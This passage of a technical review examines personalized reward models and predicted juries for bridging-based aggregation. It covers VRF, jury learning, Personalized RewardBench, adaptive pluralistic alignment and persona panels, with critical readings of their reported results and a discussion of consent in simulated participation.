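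An encoder turns each of the rater's comparisons into an estimated position and a variance. VRF combines these estimates, giving more weight to those with lower variance. For example, if one comparison gives position 1 with variance 1 and another gives position 4 with variance 2, the combined estimate is position 2 with variance 0.67. Each of the K features has a distribution in the same space, learned from all raters, and VRF gives a rater larger weights on the features whose distributions are closest to the rater's. Because raters share these feature distributions, VRF can use what it learned from other raters even when a new rater has made only one comparison.

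VRF also moves its predictions closer to 50% when the features disagree. It divides the reward difference by √(1 + πs²/8), where s² is the variance of the feature differences, weighted by the rater's weights. In the example, A minus B is (1, −2), and s² is 1.44 for both raters. The predicted chance that Rater 1 prefers A falls from 60% to 58%, and the predicted chance that Rater 2 prefers B falls from 80% to 75%. This adjustment depends only on the weights and features, so it doesn't distinguish well-established mixed tastes from unknown ones. A rater whose answers to a hundred comparisons show that they value both features equally gets the same adjustment as a newcomer with the same estimated weights.

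All these methods can also treat a passing circumstance as a lasting trait. A person who picks the shorter answer while in a hurry at work may want detail at home. *EpiPersona* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate the two. Its model matches each of a rater's past choices to the nearest entry in a learned list of persona types, represents the rater by the set of matched entries, and combines that set with the current question to predict the next choice. In a plain factorization, a rater's weights are the same for every question. Lee and colleagues leave weights that vary with the question or change over time to future work.

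### Tests on people absent from training

Lee and colleagues compared the methods on three datasets, building each method on a language model with 0.6 billion parameters. In PersonalLLM, ten existing reward models score eight answers to each prompt, and each simulated user is a random set of weights on the ten scores. TL;DR contains people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts. In PRISM, people from 75 countries talked with language models and scored the replies. Half of the raters in each dataset supplied training data, and the other half supplied a few comparisons only after training.

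The table gives the percentage of pairs in which a model correctly predicted a new rater's choice.

| Dataset | New raters | Comparisons from each | Shared model | VPL | PAL | LoRe | VRF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM (most diverse users) | 1,000 | 9 | 90.5 | 86.9 | 89.3 | 88.6 | 95.1 |
| TL;DR (150 comparisons per training rater) | 20 | 50 | 60.4 | 56.7 | 60.6 | 61.0 | 62.4 |
| PRISM | 623 | about 10 | 60.2 | 58.8 | 60.8 | 59.7 | 61.6 |

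The shared model is an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model trained on everyone's comparisons. VPL, PAL and LoRe fall below it in six of the nine cases and never beat it by more than 0.6 percentage points. PReF scores 94.4% on familiar users of PersonalLLM but only 81.1% on new ones. VRF beats the shared model throughout, by 4.6 points on simulated users but only 2.0 and 1.4 points on real people.

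Results on simulated users probably overstate how well the approach works, because each simulated user's ratings come from a weighted sum of shared scores, which is the form the model assumes. Real people are less consistent and may not have fixed weights. Increasing the language model from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters raised VRF's accuracy for new PRISM raters only from 60.6% to 61.2%.

VRF's developers made the comparison, and the older methods may do better in the settings they were designed for. LoRe and PReF reported gains over shared models. But a 2025 study by Rezk and colleagues found that shared models often match or beat personalized ones, both in predicting choices and in the quality of the answers they help produce.

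On PRISM, Lee and colleagues varied the number of comparisons each new rater supplied from one to nine, and VRF was the most accurate method at every step. Its lead over PAL, the next best method, was widest with a single comparison, at 1.9 points. One comparison provides very little information about a person, so a good part of VRF's advantage probably comes from better shared features and a better starting guess. Its training procedure also matters. When the team replaced the cautious version of the loss with the ordinary one, accuracy for new PRISM raters dropped to 58.1%, below that of the shared model.

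VRF's probabilities are also better calibrated than the shared model's on PRISM. The average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies was 0.027, compared with 0.084 for the shared model. Calibration did not improve on the larger version of TL;DR. It matters for any program that, like Supernotes, samples votes from the predicted probabilities. As in Supernotes, the figures pool all raters, so opposite errors on the two sides can cancel out.

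Lee and colleagues also used the reward models for best-of-n selection. GPT-5 mini wrote eight answers in different styles, and each method picked one for a given PRISM participant. GPT-5.1 then read the participant's profile and compared that pick with the shared model's. VRF had the highest win rate, but the participants did not judge these answers themselves. The team also rescaled the win rates against the lowest one, so the chart shows which method did best but not how often it beat the shared model.

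### What happens when raters swap vectors

The DeepMind and Supernotes experiments did not show whether selection with individual predictions works because it uses information about particular people. One direct test is to give each person somebody else's vector and see whether the results get worse. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (Ma, Zhang and Zhao, 2026), which proposes a rival selection method, reports this test as a side analysis.

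The test used explanations of why a product or place would suit a particular customer of Amazon, Yelp or Google. A language model wrote 64 explanations for each case, and each reward model picked one after learning from comparisons based on up to eight of the customer's other reviews. Each pick's ROUGE-L score rises with the length of the longest sequence of words it shares with a reference text based on the customer's own review. On the Amazon data, GPO scored 0.269, VPL 0.263, PReF and PAL 0.260, and LoRe 0.250. SynthesizeMe, which prompts a language model with a written persona, scored 0.196, close to a random pick.

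Giving every customer another customer's parameters or examples changed each trained method's score by at most 0.0008. The trained methods were clearly better than chance on these data, but hardly any of that improvement came from information about individual customers' tastes.

The team attributes this to the drafting model having the customer's profile in its prompt, so all 64 explanations were already personal and the remaining task was to recognize a good one. A policy trained for bridging would write without any one rater's profile, and its drafts would differ more in whom they please, so individual vectors would matter more. Word overlap is also a crude measure of approval. Still, a developer who reports that a predicted panel picks better texts could run the same swap with almost no extra work. Without that test, it remains possible that the panel only scores general quality.

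### Personalized RewardBench

Developers often compare reward models on a benchmark, a fixed set of answer pairs in which the better answer is already known. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark in which the better answer depends on who asked. It has 2,830 questions on the arts, lifestyle and society, each from a different user. Each question comes with that user's earlier questions and a list of points that a good answer for them should address. For each question, Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer to cover those points and another to avoid them.

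Human annotators gave the chosen answers 4.8 to 4.9 out of 5 for meeting the user's personal criteria and the rejected ones about 1.5. The rejected answers also scored 0.4 to 0.7 points lower on helpfulness, so the ratings don't quite support Ma and colleagues' conclusion that the answers in a pair differ only in personal fit. Simple classifiers that used only style features, such as sentence length or the frequency of function words, identified the chosen answer 61% to 65% of the time, so accuracy in the sixties is weak evidence of personalization.

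Without information about the user, general reward models mostly scored between 60% and 75%, with a best result of 75.9% from Gemini 3 Flash on lifestyle questions. Given the true list of points, the same model reached 98% to 99%, so the pairs have clear answers for a judge who knows what the user wants. Working that out from the user's history is much harder, and adding the raw history to the prompt made general reward models less accurate. Using a separate model trained to turn the history into a list of likely criteria restored the lost accuracy and often improved on the original score.

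Ma and colleagues also trained versions of the rater-conditioned models on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. The table shows accuracy averaged over the three subject areas for two sizes of the Llama language model, with and without a user profile.

| Method | 3 billion, no profile | 3 billion, profile | 8 billion, no profile | 8 billion, profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
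| Bradley–Terry | 70.4% | 68.5% | 59.2% | 61.1% |
| GPO | 64.0% | 66.1% | 64.3% | 65.3% |
| VPL | 54.9% | 56.3% | 64.2% | 66.6% |
| PAL | 58.6% | 52.7% | 49.9% | 55.3% |

The ordinary Bradley–Terry model without a profile has the best average. With the larger language model, profiles help every method a little, but none catches up. This is a harsh test because the benchmark has only one question per user and no past comparisons, so the team had to replace the part of each method that learns from a person's choices. They gave VPL a written profile and replaced PAL's fitted weights with weights that a network predicts from recent posts. The results are therefore weak evidence of how the original methods perform when they have comparisons to learn from, but they do suggest that a text profile is a poor substitute for those comparisons.

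A benchmark is most useful if a high score predicts better outputs when the reward model guides a policy. To check this, the team tested six general reward models, none of them conditioned on the rater, with a language model of half a billion parameters. Each reward model picked the best of 16 answers from the language model in one test, and provided the reward for training it by reinforcement learning in the other. Another language model then judged whether the resulting answers met the users' criteria.

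The rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and output quality was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for reinforcement learning, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. For an earlier benchmark, PersonalRewardBench, the correlations were between 0.03 and 0.14. Ma and colleagues call their benchmark a faithful predictor of how a reward model will steer a policy. That seems too strong, because with six models a correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

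The correlations depend heavily on InternLM2-1.8B, which had the lowest benchmark accuracy of the six models, about 54%, yet came second in both downstream tests. Without it, the correlations would be 0.7 and 0.9. Six models are too few to tell whether its result is a fluke or a sign that pairwise accuracy misses something important. Reinforcement learning also made results worse in several cases. On arts questions, four of the six trained policies met the users' criteria less often than the untrained one. The team had removed the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, which makes over-optimization more likely.

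### When differences between raters identify the features

A model can learn good features only if the raters in its data care about different things. Suppose every training rater has the weights (0.8, 0.2). An answer with features (2, 1) and another with features (3, −3) both have a reward of 1.8 for these raters, so their comparisons can't distinguish the two, however many there are. A new rater with weights (0.2, 0.8) would give the first answer 1.2 and the second −1.8. If the model learned the features (3, −3) for an answer whose true features are (2, 1), it would predict the training raters perfectly and the new rater very badly.

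Adding a few raters with weights (0.2, 0.8) to the training data solves the problem in this example. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) states the general condition with the matrix G, the average of w_u w_uᵀ over all raters. If an error changes the features of an answer by the vector g, then gᵀGg is the average squared change in the raters' rewards. In the example, g is (1, −4). When all raters have weights (0.8, 0.2), gᵀGg is 0, so the error changes no rater's reward. When half have the other weights, it is 4.5. If G has full rank, meaning that the raters' weight vectors span all K dimensions, every possible error changes at least one rater's reward.

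Kang's actual condition is looser, because it ignores errors that would never change which answer is best for a user. He proves that when it holds, a learner that always acts on its current best estimate, and never experiments on purpose, has regret that stays below a fixed limit however long it runs. Regret is the total reward that users lose when the learner does not give them their favourite answers. According to his second theorem, when the condition fails, regret grows with the logarithm of time for a broad class of learners.

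The second theorem is less convincing. Kang assumes throughout that each user's best answer beats every alternative by some minimum margin. If two candidate models come to agree on all the existing users' rewards, that margin forces them to recommend the same answers, so the remaining error in the features does not affect those users. It is therefore hard to see how his condition could fail while his other assumptions hold. His theorem for learning from stored comparisons does not list diversity among its conditions either, although the abstract presents it as essential. In practice, the risk is to new users, as in the example above, but his theorems cover a fixed set of users.

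The margin is a strong assumption for language models, which can always write a near-copy of the best answer. Kang defends it by arguing that people cannot reliably judge such small differences. His evidence is a simulation with 10 users and 10 features, in which regret built up early and then levelled off, as predicted. The run lasted 400,000 rounds, or about 40,000 comparisons per user, while a typical PRISM participant supplies fewer than 20. All the simulated populations in the online test were diverse, so the experiment does not show what happens without diversity.

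For bridging, the variety of raters recruited can matter more than their number. A population of two uniform camps has only two distinct weight vectors, so comparisons from a million such people would identify at most two directions. The model could predict both camps well and still misjudge anyone whose concerns don't match either camp's. Adding more raters from the same camps would not help, but adding a few hundred people with unusual combinations of views might.

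### From individual accuracy to a bridging score

The tests by Lee and colleagues and in Personalized RewardBench measure how often a model correctly predicts one person's choice between two answers. Neither test combines predictions for people who disagree and compares the result with a real combined score. Good average accuracy can hide the errors that matter most, as the four-rater example for Community Notes showed. Suppose 80% of raters belong to one camp and 20% to another, and the camps disagree on a quarter of all pairs. A model that predicts the majority's choice for everyone is right 95% of the time but wrong about the minority on every pair the camps disagree about.

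The existing datasets make a better test difficult. PRISM participants scored replies in their own conversations, and each question in Personalized RewardBench belongs to one user, so two people have rarely rated the same text. TL;DR has only 40 usable raters in this setup. PersonalLLM would allow a combined score for each answer, but its users are simulated. Community Notes data are better suited because many raters with known factors have judged the same notes. A developer could fit one of these models to past ratings, predict the votes on later notes, and compare the predicted note intercepts with the real ones, as De and colleagues did for Supernotes.

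Another problem is what the raters disagree about. The axis in Community Notes is largely political, whereas reward models for chat assistants learn from whatever their users disagree about. When Lee and colleagues asked a language model to describe the features that VRF had learned from PRISM, the labels included "conversational & natural" and "direct & structured". These labels describe style, even though PRISM was designed to cover values and controversial subjects. An answer with broad appeal to people who like brief replies and people who like chatty ones may still offend people on one side of a political divide.

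Scores from different raters are also not on a common scale, so a rule that protects the least satisfied rater is as unreliable here as it was with DeepMind's welfare functions. Averaging over raters is safer for ranking, because adding a constant to one rater's scores raises every answer's average equally. A developer could therefore take the mean reward within each camp, average the camps with equal weight, and rank drafts for the same question by the result. The absolute value of that score would still be meaningless, so it could not replace a fixed threshold such as the 0.40 that X uses. To support a threshold, the model needs ratings on a scale with fixed points, such as "helpful" and "not helpful". Somebody also has to decide which raters make up each camp.

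## Choosing whose predicted votes count: jury learning and its successors

A developer who can predict every rater's judgement still has to choose which raters to consult. In ordinary training, the model learns the views of whoever labelled the data. Gordon and colleagues calculated that this default jury was 74% White for one large collection of social media comments. In their method, jury learning, the developer specifies whose judgements should count and in what proportions. Supernotes, which came later, chose its jurors at random.

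### How jury learning reaches a verdict

Gordon and colleagues applied the method to toxicity, meaning whether a comment is rude or hateful enough for a platform to act on. Their dataset contains 107,620 comments, each rated from 0 to 4 by five annotators from a pool of 17,280. If a rating of 1 or more counts as toxic, two annotators of the same comment disagree 35.9% of the time.

The rater-conditioned model combines the comment's text, a learned vector for the annotator, and learned vectors for the annotator's groups, such as gender, race and political affiliation. It learns each group vector from the ratings of everyone in that group, which helps because most annotators rated only about 20 comments. The annotator's own vector captures how they differ from their groups.

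A practitioner, such as a forum moderator, then describes who should fill each of the jury's 12 seats. One seat might go to a conservative and another to a Black woman. The program picks random annotators who fit the descriptions, predicts their ratings and averages them. It does this for 100 juries and returns the median of the 100 averages. A few badly predicted annotators hardly affect the median, but Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that it protects less against errors shared by most jurors. The program also reports how many of the juries would have decided differently.

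The makeup of a jury can depend on the comment, for example by combining six permanent members with six from whichever group the comment is about. The program can also find the smallest change to a jury that would reverse its verdict. Suppose the model predicts an average rating of 1.4 from women and 0.5 from men. A jury of six women and six men averages 0.95, just below the threshold of 1. Replacing one man with a woman raises the average to 1.025 and reverses the verdict.

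### How accurate the predicted jurors are

On new comments, jury learning's predictions for individual annotators were off by an average of 0.61 points, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier, which makes the same prediction for everyone. A version of jury learning with group information but no individual vectors was off by 0.81, so about two thirds of the improvement came from the individual vectors. The standard classifier was least accurate for Black annotators, with an average error of 1.12, which jury learning reduced to 0.65.

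Gordon and colleagues also tested combined predictions, which the studies of personalized reward models did not. For 550 comments with ten ratings each, they compared the average predicted rating with the average real one. Their model's error was 0.27, compared with 0.41 for the standard classifier. Like the calibration plots for Supernotes, this test pools ratings from both sides of any disagreement.

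An individual vector helps only if the model has seen other ratings by the same person. Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, retested jury learning with a newer text encoder on five datasets. Jury learning was often among the second-best methods but did much worse on the toxicity dataset, which draws on the same collection of comments as the original study. Only 40% of that dataset's annotators appeared in both the training and test data, compared with 85% to 92% in the others. Unfamiliar annotators are a plausible cause, though Xu and colleagues' own model also learns a vector for each annotator and performed best on those comments.

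Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, instead describe each annotator in words, using demographic details and survey answers about their experiences online. On the same collection of comments, this reduced the average error from 0.88 to 0.69. A new annotator could fill in the survey without rating any comments. But fewer than 9% of the distinct profiles belonged to more than one annotator, so the model may have partly learned to recognize individuals.

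### The juries that moderators chose

Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries for an imaginary platform, and analysed the choices of 16. Most wanted a diverse jury, and ten prioritised groups targeted in the sample comments. Their juries had 2.9 times the default share of non-White members and 31.5 times the default share of non-binary members.

On average, these juries reversed the standard classifier's verdict on 13.6% of comments. Pairs of annotators disagreed about these comments 46.4% of the time, compared with 37.2% for the rest. However, the comparison changes the prediction model as well as the jury. Jury learning predicts individual ratings more accurately, so some verdicts would probably have changed even with the default jury. Gordon and colleagues do not report how many, so the 13.6% measures the effect of the whole method and may overstate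 the effect of choosing different jurors.

### Adaptive pluralistic alignment

A jury drawn from one dataset becomes outdated as opinions change. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, proposes a way to update it without repeating the expensive parts of training. The method has three stages:

1. **Reward model personalization.** The system learns a reward model for each annotator with a method such as LoRe, which gives every person a few weights on shared reward functions.
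2. **Democratic filtering.** A language model writes several candidate answers. Each juror's reward model ranks them, and a voting rule selects the answer that the user sees.
3. **Jury adaptation.** Developers later put some of the original comparison questions to new people. They fit only the newcomers' weights, leave the shared reward functions unchanged, and add the newcomers to the pool of possible jurors.

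Freedman illustrated the method with simulated people from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries. Each person has six weights, one for each "moral foundation" in a psychology questionnaire: care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. Freedman chose the typical weights by hand. Three quarters of the 16th-century population are traditionalists who strongly value authority and purity, while 70% of the 21st-century population are progressives. Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic language model, wrote all the candidate answers, and two fresh instances of the model rated them on the six foundations.

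The program estimated each person's weights from 20 noisy comparisons. On new questions, the estimated weights ranked pairs of answers the same way as the true weights 86% to 91% of the time, depending on the century. Juries of 30 then chose among ten answers to each of three questions. Some juries came from a single century, and others had ten members from each century. Freedman drew each type of jury 200 times and counted the votes under four rules. Plurality counts first choices, and instant runoff repeatedly eliminates the answer with the fewest first choices. Borda awards points by rank, and Copeland counts wins in pairwise contests.

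The table describes the answers that won most often.

| Question | 16th century | 20th century | 21st century | Mixed: plurality and runoff | Mixed: Borda and Copeland |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal rights for women? | No, God set man over woman | Women have earned the vote through war work | Yes, without conditions | No, God set man over woman | Women have earned the vote through war work |
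| Should husbands head the household? | Yes, wives are unfit to rule | Yes, but a good husband listens | No | Yes, wives are unfit to rule | Yes, but a good husband listens |
| Should the state punish witches? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

For the single-century juries, all four voting rules selected the same answer in seven of nine cases. In the other two, both from the 21st century, the rules selected different versions of "no". For the mixed juries, the rules selected the same answer only on the witchcraft question. Freedman suggests that the voting rule may matter more when jurors come from different populations. But the 20th-century jurors' rankings were almost as varied as those of the mixed juries, and all four rules still gave the same answer on each of the three questions. Freedman acknowledges that three questions are too few to show when the rule matters.

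The 20th-century verdict on witches shows how little can be learned about real people from the simulation. Half of that population values authority and purity, and nothing in the model represents whether someone believes in witches. Freedman notes that the hand-picked weights largely determine the choices of a homogeneous group. The experiment also uses six predetermined features, so it skips the hard part of the first stage, which is learning the features from people's choices. The simulated people choose according to the same formula that the program fits, so 86% to 91% is close to a best case.

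Freedman also derives a limit on how far a jury recruited over the last ω periods can differ from the current population. The limit accounts for errors in the estimated weights, chance variation in who is recruited, and staleness. If the population's weights shift by at most δ per period, staleness is at most (ω − 1)δ/2. With five periods and δ = 0.1, that is 0.2. A longer window provides more jurors but includes older opinions. Adding jurors reduces the error from chance slowly. At the rate Freedman expects with six weights, halving that error would take roughly 32 times as many jurors.

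The limit covers only differences that the original reward functions can express. If people begin to care about something those functions miss, the calculated error can stay small while the jury misrepresents their preferences. The shared functions also weaken Freedman's suggestion that a diverse jury would be harder for a policy to exploit. Other jurors may outvote one whose weights are badly estimated, but a flaw in a shared function affects every juror who gives that function weight.

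### One set of predictions, three winners

Suppose a chatbot has three draft answers about a town's plan to ban cars from its main street. Of every 12 residents, nine support the ban and three oppose it. One of the three opponents is disabled and depends on parking there. The table gives each group's average predicted rating of each answer, on a scale from 0 to 1, followed by the scores from three juries. The numbers in brackets are each jury's seats for supporters, other opponents and disabled opponents, in that order.

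| | Supporters | Other opponents | Disabled opponents | Uniform jury (9, 2, 1) | Balanced jury (6, 4, 2) | Jury weighted to the affected (5, 1, 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 | **0.74** | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Draft B | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.68 | **0.67** | 0.51 |
| Draft C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.57 | **0.70** |

With the same predictions, Draft A wins when every resident has an equal chance of a seat, Draft B wins when supporters and opponents have six seats each, and Draft C wins when disabled residents have half the seats.

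A developer can also balance the two sides through the aggregation rule. Suppose supporters have a rater factor of +1 and opponents −1. If the note intercept is fitted to the uniform jury by plain least squares, it is midway between the two sides' means, so it ranks the drafts exactly as the balanced jury does.

Giving a small group extra seats makes the result depend more on predictions about that group, for which there may be little data. Suppose the model has too little data to distinguish disabled residents from everyone else, so it predicts the same 0.5 for them on Draft C. Draft C's score from the jury weighted toward those affected then falls from 0.70 to 0.50, and Draft B wins, even though disabled residents have reserved seats and prefer Draft C.

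### Who should have a seat?

The case for a uniform jury is that everyone counts equally and nobody has to decide whose views deserve extra weight. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) accepts equal weighting of stated preferences when the aim is to increase total immediate welfare, though it treats those preferences only as information about what matters. With a uniform jury, however, many small preferences can outweigh one large loss. In the example, the disabled resident prefers Draft C to Draft A by 0.7, but nine supporters each prefer Draft A by 0.4, for a total of 3.6.

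If a developer wants to forecast whether a note will reach Helpful status on X, the predicted panel should resemble the contributors who will vote on it, including the most active ones, whose long records also make them easier to predict. But a group that gives accurate forecasts isn't necessarily a fair choice for other purposes. Fleisig and colleagues cite earlier work which found that combined labels match White annotators' opinions better than Black annotators' because annotation pools include too few Black people.

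A statistical measure of reliability also cannot determine who should be on the jury. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) uses language models as jurors on questions with one correct answer, so it makes sense to give more weight to models that are right more often. When people disagree about whether a joke is demeaning, there is no such answer to measure their reliability against.

Fleisig and colleagues argue for consulting the people a text may harm, because they bear the consequences and usually have the most relevant experience. They also worry that a practitioner's background could bias the choice of jury. Their system therefore uses one model to predict which group a comment targets and another to predict how members of that group would rate it. This reduced the error in predicting the target group's average rating by 22%. The system chooses the group automatically, but if the first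 model identifies the wrong group, the second will predict the wrong people's ratings.

*The Axiom of Consent* (2026) makes a similar argument that applies beyond offensive comments. It defends weighting people by their stakes, so that a large group with little at risk cannot automatically override a smaller group that bears the consequences. It also acknowledges that some stakes cannot be compared on one scale, and that weighting does not replace rights that no majority should be able to trade away. Whoever assigns the weights would face the same problem as in the village school example.

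One alternative is to start with equal weights and limit how much anyone may lose. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) shows mathematically that such a limit works like extra weight for the people who would otherwise lose more than it allows. This rule doesn't require reserving jury seats in advance, but it again requires scores on a common scale.

Balancing a jury is meant to keep a larger camp from winning just because it has more members. This suits a bridging score, but someone has to choose which characteristics to balance. A jury balanced between left and right could still contain no one with a disability, and each characteristic added to a seat's description leaves fewer annotators who match it. In the moderators' experiment, Gordon and colleagues had to drop about 4% of the requested seat descriptions because the data contained too few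 matching people.

Average satisfaction isn't enough to choose between these juries either. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) simulated how the choice of raters affects which language model a population receives. Sampling 100 White people appeared to give better average outcomes across the US population than a representative sample of 100 people, but non-White people were worse off. The average gives most weight to the largest group, so using it to compare juries favours the uniform view. For bridging, a better test would report real approval separately for each side and for the people most affected.

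### Votes that nobody cast

The annotators in jury learning rated comments for an earlier study, and the model can predict their votes on any number of new cases without their knowledge or involvement. Gordon and colleagues recommend telling future annotators about the privacy risks, since details such as sexual orientation may be useful for selecting jurors but dangerous if they leak. Telling annotators about these risks still does not give them a say in a particular decision.

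Critics of simulated participation consider this a basic flaw. *The illusion of artificial inclusion* (2024) argues that replacing human participants with language models represents people only in a very weak sense. *Cognitive Digital Twins* (2026) warns that decision-makers may treat a simulated community's acceptance of a policy as the community's own. They are most tempted to do this when consulting real people would be slower, more expensive or likely to meet resistance. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) adds that legitimacy depends on informed consent, and that people cannot consent to a process they do not understand. People can see that votes count equally when ballots are counted, but not when a neural network predicts them.

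Some proposals address the objection about consent by giving people control of their own representatives. *One Person, One Bot* (2025) discusses "augmented democracy", in which each citizen's personal AI agent could vote on their behalf. If people can inspect, correct and withdraw their agents, this resembles delegation more than surveillance. Jury learning and adaptive pluralistic alignment could offer similar controls, but neither study tested them.

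Defenders can also point out that many people would otherwise have no influence. *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* (2025) examined AI votes cast for people who abstain. These votes could preserve winning projects that would have lost without them, and were more effective at this under voting rules designed for fairness than under majority voting. This supports adding predicted votes to real ones, but does not justify replacing people who are willing to take part.

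The lack of deliberation is harder to remedy. Jury learning uses a selected group that votes, but Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that it omits the discussion. Its predictions reflect what people thought when they rated earlier texts. In the Habermas Machine experiments, by contrast, participants' opinions moved closer together after they read and criticized group statements. *Habermolt* (2026) proposes delegating deliberation to AI representatives, but an exchange between representatives cannot give the people they represent the experience of hearing other views.

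*Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* (2022) found that participants considered expert panels the most legitimate way to moderate content and were wary of human juries of other users. Participants often said that algorithms, unlike people, do not bring their own beliefs to a decision. A predicted jury could seem more legitimate for this reason, even though it is designed to reproduce people's beliefs.

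How serious these objections are depends on how the predictions are used. The choice of jurors matters much more for a policy trained on predicted votes than for AI-written notes on X, which real raters still judge. Gordon and colleagues recommend that organizations publish the composition of their juries and let anyone try alternatives. They also warn that a platform could use a jury to avoid blame for its own decisions.

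A citizens' assembly, rather than the developer, could choose the jury. *Artificial intelligence and democracy* (2025) describes how countries such as Ireland and France have used these assemblies, whose members deliberate before voting, to address doubts about legitimacy. An assembly could decide which groups need seats on the jury and when a prediction must go to a real vote, without judging every text.

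## Panels of language models that play the raters

To build a persona panel, a developer describes a person to a language model, asks how that person would rate a text, and repeats the question with other descriptions until the panel is large enough. The model needs no further training. Jury learning needs earlier ratings from each juror to predict that person's votes well, but a persona panel needs none, so the descriptions can cover people who have never rated anything or who don't exist. A panel is only useful for bridging, though, if its personas disagree about the same texts as the people they represent.

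### What the model knows about each person

Developers have built personas from anything between a few census categories and a two-hour interview.

| Source of the persona | What the model receives along with the text | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Demographics | Age, gender, country, education and similar facts | A rating, or a choice between two answers |
| Past choices | A written persona and some of the person's earlier comparisons | A choice between two answers |
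| Guided dialogue | The whole conversation, including the person's comments on examples | Probabilities for two labels, such as "respectful" and "disrespectful" |
| Long interview | What the person said about their life and views | An answer to a survey question |

Demographic prompts are the cheapest option, and they let a developer match the panel to a country's population. *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026) uses the Korean release of Nvidia's Nemotron-Personas, which contains about a million fictional people. Their sex, age, education, occupation and region follow official statistics, and a language model wrote their hobbies and life stories.

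A panel that matches the census may not match the country's opinions. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues, 2026) compared two open-weight chat models with more than 70,000 real answers from the US part of the World Values Survey. Adding several personal attributes to the prompt did not clearly improve the match overall and often made it significantly worse. Results for most questions hardly changed, but those for a few questions and some underrepresented subgroups were greatly distorted.

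Some developers give their personas more detail. *Beyond a Single Judge* (2026) draws varied panels from 1,000 personas to rate screenshots of user interfaces, and each persona has a bank of questions answered in character. The paper reasonably argues that calling one judge many times reduces noise without adding viewpoints. But when the personas are synthetic, the extra answers add no information about real people.

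*SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that uses a real user's past choices between chatbot answers, usually 5 to 15 of them, to predict the user's later choices. A language model guesses which answer the user preferred and why, and the program discards the explanations that led to a wrong guess. The program does this ten times with different subsets of the choices and keeps the set of explanations that best predicts choices it had held back. The model then writes a persona based on these explanations. The program repeats the guessing with the persona in the prompt to find which past choices are the most useful examples. It then includes the persona and these examples in the prompt for every later prediction.

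The table shows how often Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion parameters, predicted new choices correctly, depending on the information in its prompt. The last row is for an ordinary reward model of the same size that Ryan and colleagues trained on other comparisons from the two datasets.

| | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 56.7% | 54.4% |
| Demographics | – | 53.9% |
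| Written persona | 53.7% | 53.8% |
| Examples of past choices | 62.0% | 57.8% |
| Persona and examples | 62.0% | 57.0% |
| Shared reward model, no user information | 71.5% | 63.5% |

All of this model's gain came from the examples. The written persona did not help it, though it did help a smaller Llama model on Chatbot Arena. Ryan and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini compare the personas with what PRISM users had said they wanted from a chatbot. It found a strong match for 56% of personas paired with their own user and for 46% to 47% of those paired with a random user. Much of a typical persona would therefore suit another user equally well.

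The shared reward model beats every prompt by a wide margin, but the test favours it because the team kept only comparisons on which five prompted language models often disagreed. This selection lowers the scores of prompted models in particular. More data per person would also improve accuracy, which rose by about 0.8 points on Chatbot Arena with each additional comparison.

*Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) describes a system that asks people to explain their preferences, since past choices show what people preferred but not why. The system shows a person a varied set of examples and collects comments on each. A language model then guesses which features the person is paying attention to and suggests others, and the person replies. If this changes the person's mind, they go through the examples again. Next, the system asks about the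 new example whose label the model is least certain the person would choose. To judge anything new, the model receives the whole conversation and returns a probability for each label.

In one study, 21 people judged whether a character picking apples in a simple game behaved respectfully. The system's balanced accuracy, which counts both labels equally, was 68%, compared with 59% for a version that collected comments without the reflective questions. In a second study, nine people judged whom a self-driving car should endanger in an unavoidable accident, and accuracy was 65% with the questions and 53% without them. Both samples are small, and participants labelled the test cases after the dialogue, which may have shaped their labels. Several changed their idea of respect after reading the system's suggestions.

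Blair and colleagues also trained a separate small neural network on 30 labels from each person. These networks scored 59% in the apple game, below the dialogue system, and 79% on the driving dilemmas, well above it. People agreed with one another more about the driving dilemmas, and a single network trained on everyone's labels did almost as well there (77%). In the apple game, the pooled network did no better than guessing. The dialogue seems most useful when people disagree and labels are scarce, which is also when a bridging score is hardest to predict.

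### Generative social choice

*Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) uses a prompted model inside a voting procedure that has a mathematical guarantee. The procedure produces a short list of statements that represents a population's opinions proportionally, rather than one statement that everybody accepts. The statements may contradict one another.

"Generative Social Choice" uses two kinds of language model query. In a discriminative query, written DISC(i, α), the model receives what person i has written on the subject and a new statement α, and predicts the rating that person would give it. This makes the prompted model a rater-conditioned reward model, the role for which DeepMind trained a separate network. In a generative query, the model is asked to write the statement that maximizes the r-th highest rating in a group. If r is the size of the group, this is the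 statement whose lowest rating is as high as possible, which is close to the aim of bridging. If r is 1, only one person has to rate the statement highly.

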